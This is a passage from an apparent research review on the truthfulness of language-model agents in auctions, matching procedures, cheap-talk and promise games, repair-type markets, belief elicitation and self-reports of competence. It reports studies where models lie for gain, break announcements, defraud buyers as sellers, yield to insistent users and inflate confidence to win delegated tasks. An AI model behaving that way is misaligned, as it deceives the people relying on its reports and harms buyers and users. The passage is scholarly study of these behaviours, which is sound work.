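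The wording should not affect an agent that is only trying to get the best available place. Job seekers often hear that they should apply where they have a realistic chance, while school authorities that use deferred acceptance tell families to rank honestly. GPT-5.2 may have learned both kinds of advice and applied whichever seemed to fit the wording. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it showed that the models' truthfulness depends partly on something other than the payoffs.

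### Ideal agents, or agents that know the textbook?

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that language models behave more like the rational, self-interested agents of economic theory than people do. The Boston results support this, since the models lied where lies were profitable and fairly easy to find. Their harmful lies in the efficiency-adjusted procedure and pointless lies in top trading cycles do not support it. An ideal agent would have lied in the efficiency-adjusted procedure only when lying helped it, and would have told the truth in top trading cycles.

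The paper attributes these failures partly to the complexity of the rules, which other research makes plausible. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested seven models and found that they often misjudged whether a match was stable, with the more basic models reporting objections that did not exist. Checking stability only requires comparing a proposed match with the lists, while predicting the effect of a lie in the efficiency-adjusted procedure requires working through several rounds of applications and rejections. The same study found that models with advanced reasoning generally understood rankings well, so GPT-5.2 might have made fewer mistakes with its reasoning switched on.

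Complexity can also explain the near-perfect results in random serial dictatorship. An applicant can see that truthful ranking is best by considering a swap of two neighbouring companies on its list. If the swap can only affect which of those two it gets, it should put the better one first. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that this limit on a swap's effect follows directly from the rules of serial dictatorship. The limit also holds in deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, but only as a consequence of strategy-proofness, which is what the applicant is trying to establish.

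On this account, deferred acceptance should be about as difficult as top trading cycles, yet the models ranked clearly more truthfully under deferred acceptance. They may have learned from their training data that honest ranking is the best strategy. In their written reasoning, some agents named the mechanism and mentioned dominant strategies, although the prompts did neither. Deferred acceptance is probably the most widely discussed of the five procedures, and nearly every discussion of it includes the advice to rank honestly.

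Hoshino and colleagues consider this kind of recognition useful. They argue that models are more likely to report as intended if designers publish clear explanations of a mechanism's properties. But, as with a fee in a second-price auction, a small change to the rules can make the standard advice wrong. Suppose each applicant in the market above may list only two companies. Under deferred acceptance, A gets no place if it truthfully lists companies 2 and 3, but gets company 1 if it lists 2 and 1 instead.

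Kitadai and Nishino (2026) point out in *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* that truthful ranking may be a "focal default" and not a considered strategy. In their registered experiment, half of the participants therefore face a reversed form of deferred acceptance, in which the best report is one's true ranking in reverse order. The participants are people, some of whom can ask a chatbot about the rules, but the same reversal would work for models. It would distinguish an agent that follows the incentive from one that copies its preference list or recalls the standard advice.

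Hoshino and colleagues' preference for strict strategy-proofness is still justified despite these doubts about the models' rationality. They argue that AI markets may need it more than human ones, because models will exploit weaknesses that people overlook. Their evidence that models succeed at this comes almost entirely from the Boston procedure, but failed attempts also did harm in the efficiency-adjusted procedure. In two markets where honest reports would have produced an efficient match under that procedure, misreports made efficient matches less common than under deferred acceptance.

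### Voting as a further test

Any two matching procedures differ in their descriptions as well as their incentives, so a model may be less truthful in top trading cycles because of the rules' length or vocabulary. Elections allow a tighter comparison because the voting rule can stay the same while the other ballots determine whether a lie helps the voter. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, opportunities to gain by lying exist under every deterministic voting rule that allows at least three candidates to win and does not make one voter a dictator.

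*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 elections under five voting rules, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The model controls one voter and sees the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120, to determine whether any would elect a candidate the voter prefers to the winner under honest voting. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

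The program can then separate three kinds of lie that a simple truthfulness rate counts as the same: those that improve the result, those that miss an available improvement, and those told when no improvement was possible. The distinction matters because lies can succeed by chance. A voter who picks ballots at random gets a better winner in 22% of the elections where that is possible, but also misreports in 93% of those where it is not. An agent that responds to incentives should do much better than 22% in the first group and seldom lie in the second. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the design and these baselines, but not yet any results for language models.

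## Reporting games in which a lie pays

If a model would tell the truth even when lying would benefit it, its truthful bids in a second-price auction are not evidence that the incentives work. The Boston procedure serves as a control because lying can help there, and models misreported their rankings mostly when doing so could get them a better place. Other controls come from games in which agents send messages about what they know or what they will do. Economists call these messages *cheap talk* when sending them does not directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify or enforce them.

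### How much a biased adviser can reveal

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. A sender learns a number between 0 and 1, called the state, with every value equally likely. It sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action chosen and the action it wanted. For example, the sender could be an adviser on commission who wants a client to invest more than is good for the client.

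Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.50, so the sender wants an action of 0.62. If the receiver believes the report, the sender should write 0.62. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.12, the sender should write 0.74. Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because the sender always gains by adding a little more than the receiver expects.

The sender can be honest if its message is vaguer, such as "low" for a state below 0.26 and "high" otherwise. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". The sender prefers whichever action is closer to its target, so it truthfully says "low" when the state is 0.20 (target 0.32) and "high" when the state is 0.30 (target 0.42). At exactly 0.26, its target is 0.38, halfway between the two actions, so it is indifferent between the messages.

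The dividing line can't be at 0.50, because the two actions would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and a sender with a state of 0.45 and a target of 0.57 would falsely say "high". In equilibrium, each interval must be 0.48 (four times the bias) longer than the one below it. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.44, so at most two fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a sender with no bias can reveal everything.

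### Models report the truth plus their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the sender. Four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), and the others included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model reported on 200 states at five levels of bias. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its payoff, and one stressed honesty.

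The models mostly sent a bare number equal to the state plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12. With no bias, they reported the exact state. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports across the three prompts were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias, so the models exaggerated even when the prompt stressed honesty.

This looks like strategic lying, because the exaggeration grows with the incentive and disappears without it. A receiver who believed the state was 0.62 would do exactly what the sender wanted. However, a sender that gives only the number 0.62 could also be requesting that action, which would be honest. Having the models complete the sentence "The state is ..." would distinguish a lie from a request.

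The exaggeration gained the senders nothing, because the receiver was a program fitted to each model's messages. It learned to subtract the bias and recovered the state almost exactly. At a bias of 0.12, the messages scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), compared with 0.18 for the two-interval equilibrium. In laboratory versions of the game, people also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

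The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium messages when the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula for the intervals is standard, so the successful models may have learned it in training.

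No model adopted the intervals without the hint, but this is not evidence of honesty, because a sender with a bias of 0.12 does better by revealing the state when the receiver has already learned to decode exact reports. It loses 0.0144 on average by doing so and 0.0496 by naming one of two intervals. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show what these models would do if vagueness reduced the sender's loss.

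### Lying about a choice already made

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, studied a simpler lie. The model secretly chooses A or B and sends the other player a message, and then the other player chooses. The model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. If the other player believes the message "I chose A", they will pick B, so the model earns the points by sending that message when it actually chose B.

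Taylor and Bergen ran this game 144 times with each of 18 models, most of them now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family. They also ran versions in which lying had no benefit. Eleven models lied significantly more in the original game than in a version where every outcome paid zero. Eleven also lied more when the other player had yet to choose than when that player had already chosen and the message could not affect the outcome.

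These comparisons matter because the highest lying rate in the original game was about 50%, and a model that paired choices and messages at random would lie about that often in both the original and control games. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small lied more in the original game than the ordinary versions did, and their lying depended more on whether it could help.

Only four models lied significantly more in the original game than in a "stag hunt", where both players do best if both choose A, but B guarantees 10 points. In the stag hunt, the models often announced A and then chose B. Taylor and Bergen suggest that this protected the models' own interests, but choosing B alone would have done that. The false message added nothing to the model's score, and it could lead a trusting partner to choose A and earn nothing.

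The study calls the deception unsolicited because the prompt never asks for it. But the prompt tells the model to earn as many of its "own individual points as possible", and repeats this after listing the payoffs. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced lying in eight models. It eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often.

### Broken promises, profitable and unprofitable

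Newer models also act differently from how they supposedly told others they would. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with groups of three to five players. In three games, players choose between two options, such as a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill. In the other three, they pick a number from 0 to 5, such as how many tokens to give to a shared pool. The model learns what everyone has announced, then chooses its real action in private.

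On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. Group size made little difference to this rate, even when the two-option games had ten players.

The prompt accounts for much of this figure. It tells the model that its goal is to maximise its final payout and adds, "You must make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome." It gives no weight to keeping one's word, and breaking an announcement carries no penalty. The experimenters also assigned the promise to the model, using the line "You publicly announced" followed by an action.

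The models can be compared with an agent that ignores its own announcement and looks only at what the others have announced. Since the scenarios cover each possible announcement equally often, this agent would break its promise in half of the two-option scenarios and five-sixths of the six-option ones, or 66.7% on average over the six games. GPT-5-mini broke its promises at exactly this rate at every group size. The average model kept its announcements somewhat more often than this agent would.

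If a model breaks promises it was assigned, it doesn't follow that it would probably break its own, although Shi and colleagues argue that it would. A model that writes its own announcement could announce what it already plans to do.

Some broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, each player earns three dollars for every unit of the group's lowest effort and pays two for every unit of its own. Suppose an agent has announced an effort of 2 and everyone else has announced 4. If everyone keeps their promises, the agent earns 2 dollars. If it raises its effort to 4 instead, it earns 4 dollars and the others gain as well, but this still counts as a lie in the experiment.

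Shi and colleagues therefore sort the broken promises by their effects, assuming that the other players keep theirs. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only by harming it. They did so 27.7% of the time when it would help the group but not themselves, and 19.3% of the time when it would help neither.

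The share of broken promises that brought a gain varies greatly between models. These figures are for groups of three, averaged over the six games:

| Model | Promises broken | Share of these that were profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 91% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 56% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 69% |
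| GPT-5-nano | 54% | 94% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 52% | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B | 33% | 49% |

GPT-5 and Llama broke about the same number of promises, but GPT-5 gained nearly every time it broke one, while Llama gained only slightly more than half the time. The GPT-5 models and Gemini behave like agents that pursue the payout described in the prompt. In the token game, where each player does best by giving nothing, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini went back on every announcement when doing so was profitable.

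Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior is harder to explain. In a game where players benefit from going to a bar only if fewer than half of them go, it reversed its announcement in every scenario with three or four players, gaining in half of them and losing in the other half. Expecting the others to break their promises too would not justify this, because its best choice would still not depend on what it had announced. The reversals look more like a reaction to the announcement than to the payoffs.

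A judging model also read 20,428 explanations that the models gave for broken promises and found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in most of them. This would be expected if the models had treated the announcement as irrelevant, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the models may not have written everything down.

### Selling a service that the buyer cannot judge

In some markets, such as car repair, buyers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed the service they paid for. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers know which. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and fixes both. A solved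 problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

Without further rules, the seller can perform one treatment and charge for the other. Suppose the small treatment is priced at 5 and the big one at 7, about what self-interested sellers charged in one-off markets. A seller that properly treats a big problem earns 1. If it performs the small treatment and charges for the big one, it earns 5, and the buyer pays 7 for a treatment that doesn't fix the problem.

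Erlei and Meub told some sellers to maximise only their own payoff. In one-off markets without further rules, these sellers and those given no objective always planned to perform the small treatment and charge the higher price. Instructions to care only about fairness, or to maximise the seller's and buyer's combined payoff, almost eliminated this fraud.

The result for sellers with no objective suggests that GPT-5.1 doesn't need a selfish instruction to cheat, but the prompt given to these sellers was not neutral. It told the model to find a strategy for the game and said that the model was not legally obliged to solve the buyer's problem. The statement about legal obligation may have implied that leaving the problem unsolved was acceptable.

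Erlei and Meub also tested two rules that restrict the seller. *Liability* requires the seller to solve the buyer's problem, which rules out the most harmful fraud. Under this rule every buyer entered the market and nobody went untreated, but sellers did not become more honest. Those that were selfish or had no stated objective still charged for the big treatment when they performed the small one.

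*Verifiability* lets the buyer see which treatment the seller performed, so the seller must charge the matching price. The seller then gains from performing the small treatment on a big problem only if the small treatment earns more profit than the big one. At prices of 3 and 7, both treatments earn 1, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. In one-off markets, self-interested sellers set prices that earned equal profits, averaging 5 and 9. They still planned widespread fraud, although it earned no more than honesty. Theory usually assumes that an indifferent seller will be honest, but the buyers did not trust these sellers to be honest, and all of them stayed away.

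The next table shows results from 16-round markets in which buyers could not recognise individual sellers. Under-treatment is the share of big problems for which the seller chose the small treatment.

| Seller's stated objective | Under-treatment, no rule | Under-treatment, verifiability | Profit per round, no rule | Profit per round, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | 2.04 | 0.69 |
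| Own payoff | 100% | 97% | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 1.7% | 0.2% | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Total payoff | 6.4% | 3.3% | −0.82 | 0.31 |

In a similar experiment with people, verifiability reduced under-treatment from 73% to 53%. Verifiability failed with self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers partly because the buyers looked for low prices and ignored the sellers' profit margins. Competition pushed the price of the big treatment below its cost of 6, so a seller who treated a big problem properly would have lost money. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds didn't reliably help either, because buyers kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them.

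A seller can also care about the buyer and still be dishonest. In the 16-round markets, sellers told to care about fairness often performed the big treatment on small problems. Erlei and Meub think they did this to reduce the gap between their own payoff and the buyer's.

### Costly honesty

An agent shows *costly honesty* when it makes a non-instrumental report, telling the truth although a lie would serve its goal better. Whether a report qualifies depends on the goal the agent actually has. The sellers who were prompted to maximise total payoff lost money by treating buyers properly, but this was not costly honesty because it served their goal. They might well lie if a lie increased the total.

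Better candidates for honesty against self-interest come from prompts with a selfish goal. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying after a moral reminder, although its instructions still told it to maximise its own points. In the token game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept between 41% and 50% of the announcements it could have profited from breaking. Qwen3 30B kept all such announcements, but it broke every promise in the bar game when playing in groups of three, so it was not following a general rule of keeping its word.

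Models such as GPT-5-mini are in one respect easier participants for a mechanism that relies on self-interest, because they pursue the payoff in their instructions and abandon an announcement when it conflicts with that payoff. A rule that makes truth the most profitable report therefore gives them a reason to report truthfully. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect bids in second-price auctions are consistent with this. But truth should be strictly more profitable than lying, by a margin the agent can recognise, since the GPT-5.1 sellers cheated even when it gained them nothing.

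If an agent reports truthfully even when a lie would earn it more, its truthful reports are no evidence that the mechanism's payments work. A designer who tests a mechanism only with such agents could miss a serious flaw.

The designer also can't rely on agents staying honest. In the market without further rules, replacing one sentence about the seller's objective raised under-treatment from 2% to 100%. A company that enters its own agent in an auction or a market writes that sentence itself, and it may profit from giving the agent a selfish objective.

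## Whether there is a private belief for a scoring rule to draw out

In the auctions and matching procedures, the prompt stated the value or preferences that a truthful report would match, but when a model forecasts whether a patient has heart disease, the prompt doesn't contain the model's own belief. The proof that the Brier score rewards honest reporting assumes that the forecaster already has a belief. Researchers disagree about what that belief would be in a language model.

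### Four ways to measure a belief

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bridge will open by June, and a researcher measures its belief in four ways.

| Measurement | Result | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability | The model answers 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask "yes or no?" in 100 separate conversations | It answers yes 90 times | 0.90 |
| Estimate the probability from its internal activity | The estimate is 0.55 | 0.55 |
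| Offer bets at different odds | It accepts only bets that break even below 0.60 | 0.60 |

The report of 0.70 is truthful by the first measure, too low by the second and too high by the other two. If the real belief is 0.60, reporting 0.70 worsens the model's expected Brier score by 0.01.

*BASIL* (2025), a method for testing whether models defer too much to users, measures a model's belief by the probability it states and assumes nothing about internal states. This is practical, but if the stated probability is the belief, a model cannot misreport its belief.

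How often a model gives an answer can differ widely from the probability it states. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model could usually restate such distributions correctly, but it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe how a population would answer more accurately than they reproduce those answers through repeated sampling. Frequencies are also a poor measure of belief when a model is asked for its best guess, because a forecaster that thinks "yes" has a probability of 0.70 should then answer "yes" every time.

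The third measure uses a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's internal activity. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe's. But the probe learns from examples labelled right or wrong and may combine information in a way the model never does, so its smaller gap doesn't prove that the model privately held the better probability.

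A model may also have more than one internal quantity for a scoring rule to draw out. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model's stated confidence mainly predicted whether it would later stand by its answer, while the probabilities it assigned to the words of the answer better predicted whether the answer was correct.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities agree with their choices. They described patients to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, with 200 for each and five repetitions. The model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

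The test has two conditions, and neither requires knowing how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. First, the stated probability should contain everything that the decision reveals about the patient. If a model states 0.30 for two groups of patients but diagnoses only one group, and that group has the disease more often, the decision used information missing from the stated probability. Second, the model should diagnose more often as its stated probability rises. Without this condition, a model that reported and decided at random would pass.

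All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed the first condition in a statistical test, but many failures were small. The first column of figures below shows how much the error in predicting the patient's true condition fell when the researchers used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The other two columns show how much stated probabilities varied across repeats of the same prompt, and how much they differed under a new prompt stating that squared error would determine the score.

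| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Variation under the same prompt | Difference under the scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

On the second condition, decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations. Six were borderline, and Llama's decisions about fever moved in the wrong direction.

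Announcing the score made no visible difference to the reports from GPT-5 or DeepSeek. Llama's reports changed by much more than its ordinary variation can explain, but this measure doesn't show whether they moved towards a belief or away from one. The scoring prompt also asked for the model's "best probability estimate", which may have affected the reports too. The study's materials include a better control, a prompt that announces absolute error instead. Absolute error rewards exaggeration, so a model that gives the same number under both rules is not responding to the score.

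A model could pass both conditions and still misreport its beliefs. Suppose an agent halves every belief before reporting it, so that 0.80 becomes 0.40. Its reports still contain all its information, and its decisions still rise with them, so it passes. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent.

Stating the payoffs makes this distortion visible. If the instructions are to act whenever the probability exceeds one in three, the halving agent will start acting when its reports reach about 0.17. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made this kind of comparison as part of a broader test. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.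 Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest.

A single inferred probability could explain the answers of the most capable models. Predictions based on this kind of inferred number put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and in the best models a single stated probability had over 90% of its predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent. An instruction to act above 20%, a rule that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins four points or loses one should all lead to the same decisions. But weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet, while the strongest model's threshold differed little.

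*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used problems where the correct probability was known. For an ideal agent, squared error is equivalent to the combined loss from decisions at every possible threshold, so an agent that believes 0.70 should act at every threshold below 0.70 and at none above it. If an agent acts at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.4, no single probability explains its choices. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always had a single switching point. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in 71% of the simplest problems and under 45% of the hardest.

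Training with a squared-error reward can also make a model's stated probabilities more accurate without producing a belief that guides its decisions. Sun and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for stating probabilities close to the correct ones. Its hail forecasts became much more accurate, but when they asked it separately whether to issue a warning, its decisions matched its forecasts 16 percentage points less often than before training.

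A model may also form a belief during a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. A model that states 0.60 in a neutral conversation and 0.70 in a scored one may therefore have reported truthfully both times after reasoning differently. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the neutral and scored questions after the same reasoning.

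### A confident user as an incentive

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) calls a model internally incentive compatible if its reports respond to evidence but not to pressure, prestige or phrasing. Under this definition, a model misreports when it agrees with an insistent user who offers no evidence.

Their benchmark separates evidence from pressure by stating how reliable the user is. For example, suppose two answers, A and B, start out equally likely and the evidence favours A by four to one, so the probability of A is 0.80. If a user who is right 90% of the time says B, the probability of A falls to 0.31 and the model should switch to B. If the user is right only half the time, the probability of A stays at 0.80, however confident the user sounds.

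Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 77% of cases when pressured without evidence, and the 3B version did so in 91%. Changes in style or in the user's prestige had no effect. The 7B model changed its answer in 54% of cases when a user with random reliability disagreed, almost as often as when an expert disagreed (60%).

Yang and Yeung copied internal activity from one run of the model into another to find where the answer forms. Activity from a run with the opposite answer reversed the decision 95% of the time, compared with 3% for activity from a run with the same answer. The effect appeared at layer 24 of 28. They then built a "clamp", which runs the model a second time on a prompt that keeps the evidence but omits the pressure. It replaces activity in the late layers of the pressured run with activity from this neutral run.

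| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Pushing activity in one fixed direction | 53% | 57% |
| Training only to resist | 100% | 1% |
| Clamp with a neutral run | 100% | 100% |
| Trained version without a neutral run | 73% | 97% |

The second column matters because a model that never changes its mind would resist pressure perfectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that yield less to users also tend to update less when they should, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that reducing one behaviour often reduces the other. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that even good scores on both don't show that a model tracks a source's reliability. Yang and Yeung partly answer this objection. They replaced the stated reliability with a track record, such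 as eight correct answers out of ten, and the clamp still worked.

The clamp's perfect score follows partly from how resistance is defined. A model resists if it gives the same answer as it would without pressure, and the clamp copies activity from a run without pressure. Anyone who can write the neutral prompt for that run could use the model's answer to it instead of the clamp. Yang and Yeung therefore present the result as an upper bound. The version that needs no neutral prompt resists only 73% of the time, in a test of 50 cases.

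The clamp also does not show that the pressured model still privately believes its first answer, because the recovered answer comes from another run. *Not One Belief* offers some evidence to the contrary. It fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and kept the probe fixed while the user objected. The probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model settled on. Pressure may therefore change the nearest thing the model has to a belief, as well as its report. The misreport also may not be strategic, since a model that learned in training to agree with users may do so without pursuing any payoff.

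### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

Economists can study belief reports without reading minds, by telling participants the correct probability. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told people the chance that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. Under the *binarized scoring rule*, a report q earned a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Because payment comes as a chance of one fixed prize, truth is optimal for cautious and bold participants alike. With a true probability of 0.8, the chances are:

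| Report | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 (truthful) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Participants who saw these figures often gave false reports, usually too close to 0.5. A second group, which learned nothing about the sizes of the incentives, made fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias. In a third group, false reports started at the same low rate and rose as feedback revealed the incentives. Participants who knew the incentives may have moved towards 0.5 because it looked like good insurance. In the table, moving from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, while the overall chance falls by only 1 point. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the bias towards 0.5, but false reports remained common.

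The same experiment would be easy to run on models. One prompt would state the probability and ask for a report, a second would add the payoff table, and a third would show the table's rows without calling them reports and ask the model to choose one. As with induced values in auctions, the prompt would have to tell the model to maximise its chance of winning. If reports were truthful under the first prompt and false under the second, the incentives would be distorting the reports. If the model also chose the wrong row under the third, the problem would be how it responds to the payoffs, not how it understands the urns.

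Capable models would probably copy 0.8 every time, so the experiment should also include draws from the urn, which would require them to calculate the correct probability. Danz and colleagues' participants also estimated probabilities from draws, and showed similar biases. This would be a better test for models than the medical comparison, where nobody knew which belief the squared-error prompt should have drawn out.

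A neutral question is not always a good baseline, though. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how reliable a stranger's report about an urn was. Models answered 0.5, which treats the report as worthless, in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the stranger, but in 77% when it described a Black schoolboy and 17% when it described a white one. Their explanations appealed to impartiality, so this answer looks more like a refusal to judge than an estimate. When the researchers scored the answers over twelve rounds and revealed the truth after each, the gap in trust between Black and white strangers fell below 0.02 in four of five model configurations. Revealing the truth also gave the models evidence, so their beliefs may have changed along with their willingness to report them.

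### Is a behavioural definition enough?

Sceptics hold that a report can be truthful or false, in the theory's sense, only if the model has a stable belief to report. The scoring-rule proof assumes a fixed belief and compares different reports. That assumption fails if asking the question produces the number, or if announcing the score changes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that when a model contradicts itself in conversation, it is unclear what evidence would identify its true belief, because its only actions are what it writes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often violate basic rules of probability, although stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation.

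Smolin and Wilder take the behavioural view that it is useful to say a model has a belief if one number predicts both what it reports and what it decides. They point out that people also contradict themselves and respond to framing. On this view, whether a particular model has a belief in a particular task is an empirical question. The behavioural view seems right for the strongest models, whose answers are too consistent to dismiss as unrelated pieces of text. The sceptical position fits weaker models better, especially those whose decisions have no single switching point.

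For many purposes a designer needs even less. Someone who buys weather forecasts can score them against the weather and keep the forecasters that do well, whatever they believe. A behavioural definition of belief also helps when outcomes arrive late, because comparing an agent's reports with its decisions under known payoffs can reveal distortion. But this comparison fails if the agent makes its test decisions fit its false reports. The agent would need a reason to do that, and it might have one if its stated confidence determined whether it got the work.

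## Reports of one's own competence when they decide who is chosen

In some multi-agent systems, a coordinating program asks each agent how likely it is to succeed, then gives the task, or the most weight in a joint decision, to the agents with the highest answers. Agents can also advertise their skills in public registries, where other agents look for help. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that a reliable agent's advertisement looks the same as one from an agent that overstates its abilities, so a provider who invests in reliability earns nothing extra for it.

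Suppose an agent reports a 0.90 chance of success on a kind of task that it completes 60% of the time. It may believe 0.90, in which case the report is truthful but the belief is overconfident. Or it may believe 0.60 and report 0.90 to get the work, which is a strategic misreport. Teaching agents to judge their chances better could correct overconfidence, but it wouldn't prevent strategic misreporting, because an agent that does this already knows its chances.

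### Overconfidence without a motive

Language-model agents overestimate themselves even when they have no evident reason to exaggerate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, even though the agents had less information then. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates.

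*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of work contracts and asked for their confidence before they accepted or declined each one. The more capable models often judged their chances no better than the others. Discussion can make these judgments worse. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose during group deliberation by about 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by about 10.5 when it was wrong.

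*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded success rates, but concluded that it was still useful for ranking. This does little to help a coordinator compare different agents. If one agent succeeds 70% of the time and reports 0.75 confidence, while another succeeds 50% of the time and reports 0.90, choosing the higher report picks the worse agent, even if each agent ranks its own tasks correctly.

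Asking models about their effort and ability may work better than asking how confident they are. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that reports of effort and ability better predicted correct answers. But an agent trying to get the work could exaggerate its ability as easily as its confidence.

### Inflation by an agent that knows its odds

One way to rule out overconfidence is to tell the agent its true chance of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b. In each trial, the model learned whether its chance was 0.85 or 0.15 and chose which of the two numbers to report to a simulated user. The user then either delegated the task or did it herself. The model earned a fee of 0.10 whenever she delegated, whether or not it succeeded, but if it failed, it could lose her trust in a second round.

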